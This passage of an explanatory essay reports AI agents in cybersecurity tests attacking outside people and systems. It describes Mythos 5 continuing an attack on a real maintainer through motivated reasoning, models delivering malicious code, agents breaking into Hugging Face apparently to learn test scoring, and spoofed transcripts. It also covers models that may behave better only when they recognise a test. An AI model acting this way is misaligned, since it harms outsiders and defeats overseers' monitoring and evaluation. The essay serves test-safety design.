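Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation without internet access. Long-running agents keep a summary of their earlier work, and the researchers edited that summary to add up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

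When the researchers gave the model the same information and asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. An agent's answers to moral questions are therefore weak evidence of what it will do halfway through a difficult task.

The model often gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, it counted his use of AI coding tools as evidence, though many real programmers use them. Its errors all favoured continuing the task, which Järviniemi and colleagues call a form of "motivated reasoning". They infer this from what the model wrote, which may not reflect what caused its behaviour.

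They then ran eight models through 100 invented cybersecurity scenarios, several times each:

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Stated that the results of its actions were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Under 10% |
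| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Under 10% |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 look far safer, but they were also much more likely to suspect that the scenario was a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 suspected this in only 2% of runs. By the rule of three, 300 clean runs would put Opus 5.5's failure rate below 1%, but only in situations that the model treats the way it treated the test scenario.

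Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement, but AISI cannot rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The size of the improvement is uncertain too. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs in Anthropic's own simulations, a hundred times the rate in the table. The two figures count different actions in different simulations, so neither measures how the model behaves in general.

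Recognising the test may have made GPT-6 Astra behave worse, not better. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) found that the model sometimes justified attacking outsiders by pointing out that they were simulated. It cited flaws in the simulation, some of them real and others nonexistent.

Bad behaviour in a test still matters when a model correctly identifies the situation as unreal, because models also mistake real work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that a model's reasoning mentioned being in a simulation 0.76% of the time during real internal work. At that rate, it would happen in 7,600 of a million tasks.

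*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The testers had mistakenly told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, in transcripts that the first search had missed.

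OpenAI had a larger incident in July 2026, when agents in one of its cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated with Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unsanctioned channel over the week of July 7 to 13. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 700 took part in the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. The investigators found that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, so testers cannot assume that a transcript accurately records what an agent did.

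### Protecting people who never enrolled

Medicine and the car industry also test products that might hurt someone, and they have standard protections:

| Protection | In drug trials or road tests | In AISI's July test | Can it protect outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review beforehand | An ethics committee examines the trial plan | AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough | Yes |
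| Consent | Patients agree to take part and may leave | The maintainer did not know about the test | No |
| Stopping rule | A committee follows the results and can recommend ending the trial | Staff ended the runs after a general security alert | Yes, if somebody is watching |
| Live control | A safety driver can brake | No purpose-built monitoring | Yes |

Nobody could have asked the maintainer for consent, because AISI did not know that an agent would choose his project. Medicine has a narrow exception for people who cannot consent. American rules let researchers study an emergency treatment on unconscious patients, but only if it offers those patients a prospect of direct benefit and the researchers consult the community first. A software maintainer gets no such benefit from an attack on his project, so the exception gives testers little support.

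An ethics committee can still consider outsiders. It could ask who might receive a message from the agent, whether the test needs the open internet, and who will tell people afterwards. AISI did inform GitHub, which hosted the project, and the users the agent had interacted with. The committee should review the test again for each new model, because AISI's original decision had been reasonable for weaker models.

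Stopping rules work best when testers do not start everything at once. In a London drug trial in 2006, doctors gave a new antibody to six healthy volunteers within a couple of hours, and all six became critically ill. European guidance now recommends treating one person first and waiting. Suppose AISI had run its 122 attempts in batches of ten, checked every transcript before starting the next batch, and stopped at the first unsanctioned action. If each run independently had a 10-in-122 chance of including one, a batch would have had a 57% chance of triggering the stop, and the average number of bad runs would have been

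10 × (10/122) / 0.57 ≈ 1.4

instead of ten. The test would have given a much less precise failure rate, but AISI could have continued in a simulation, as it later did.

A safety driver can prevent harm only while paying attention. In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who had not enrolled in the test, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted automatic braking while its own system was driving, much as AISI switched off the developers' filters.

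A person watching dozens of agents would probably do no better, so the live control has to be mostly automatic. Software between the agent and the internet can let the agent download approved tools and block everything else, including posts, messages and new accounts. This software does the same job in a test as the limiter on the delivery drone, and it works whether or not the agent treats its targets as real. A person then needs to review only the blocked attempts.

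AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on October 1 that AISI had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and that it could resume most of the paused tests. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in that summer's incidents was a lack of monitoring: "You just don't test without monitoring." According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate or review the worst ones.

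Tighter controls make a test less realistic, but the loss may be modest. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated workplace that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. A later model might be able to, since newer models are generally better at recognising tests, so testers would have to check each new model.

Developers can also keep a test realistic by recruiting the people whom the agent might harm. The email assistant's developer could pay 200 volunteers to write to one another for a month through real accounts, using invented tax returns and small sums of the developer's money. The mail server would deliver only to those 200 addresses. Knowing that they were in a study might make the volunteers more suspicious than ordinary users, but the assistant would read messages written by real people at irregular hours.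 AISI could also have recruited programmers to maintain decoy projects and review whatever code the agents sent. The programmers could have consented to the deception in advance without knowing when it would come.
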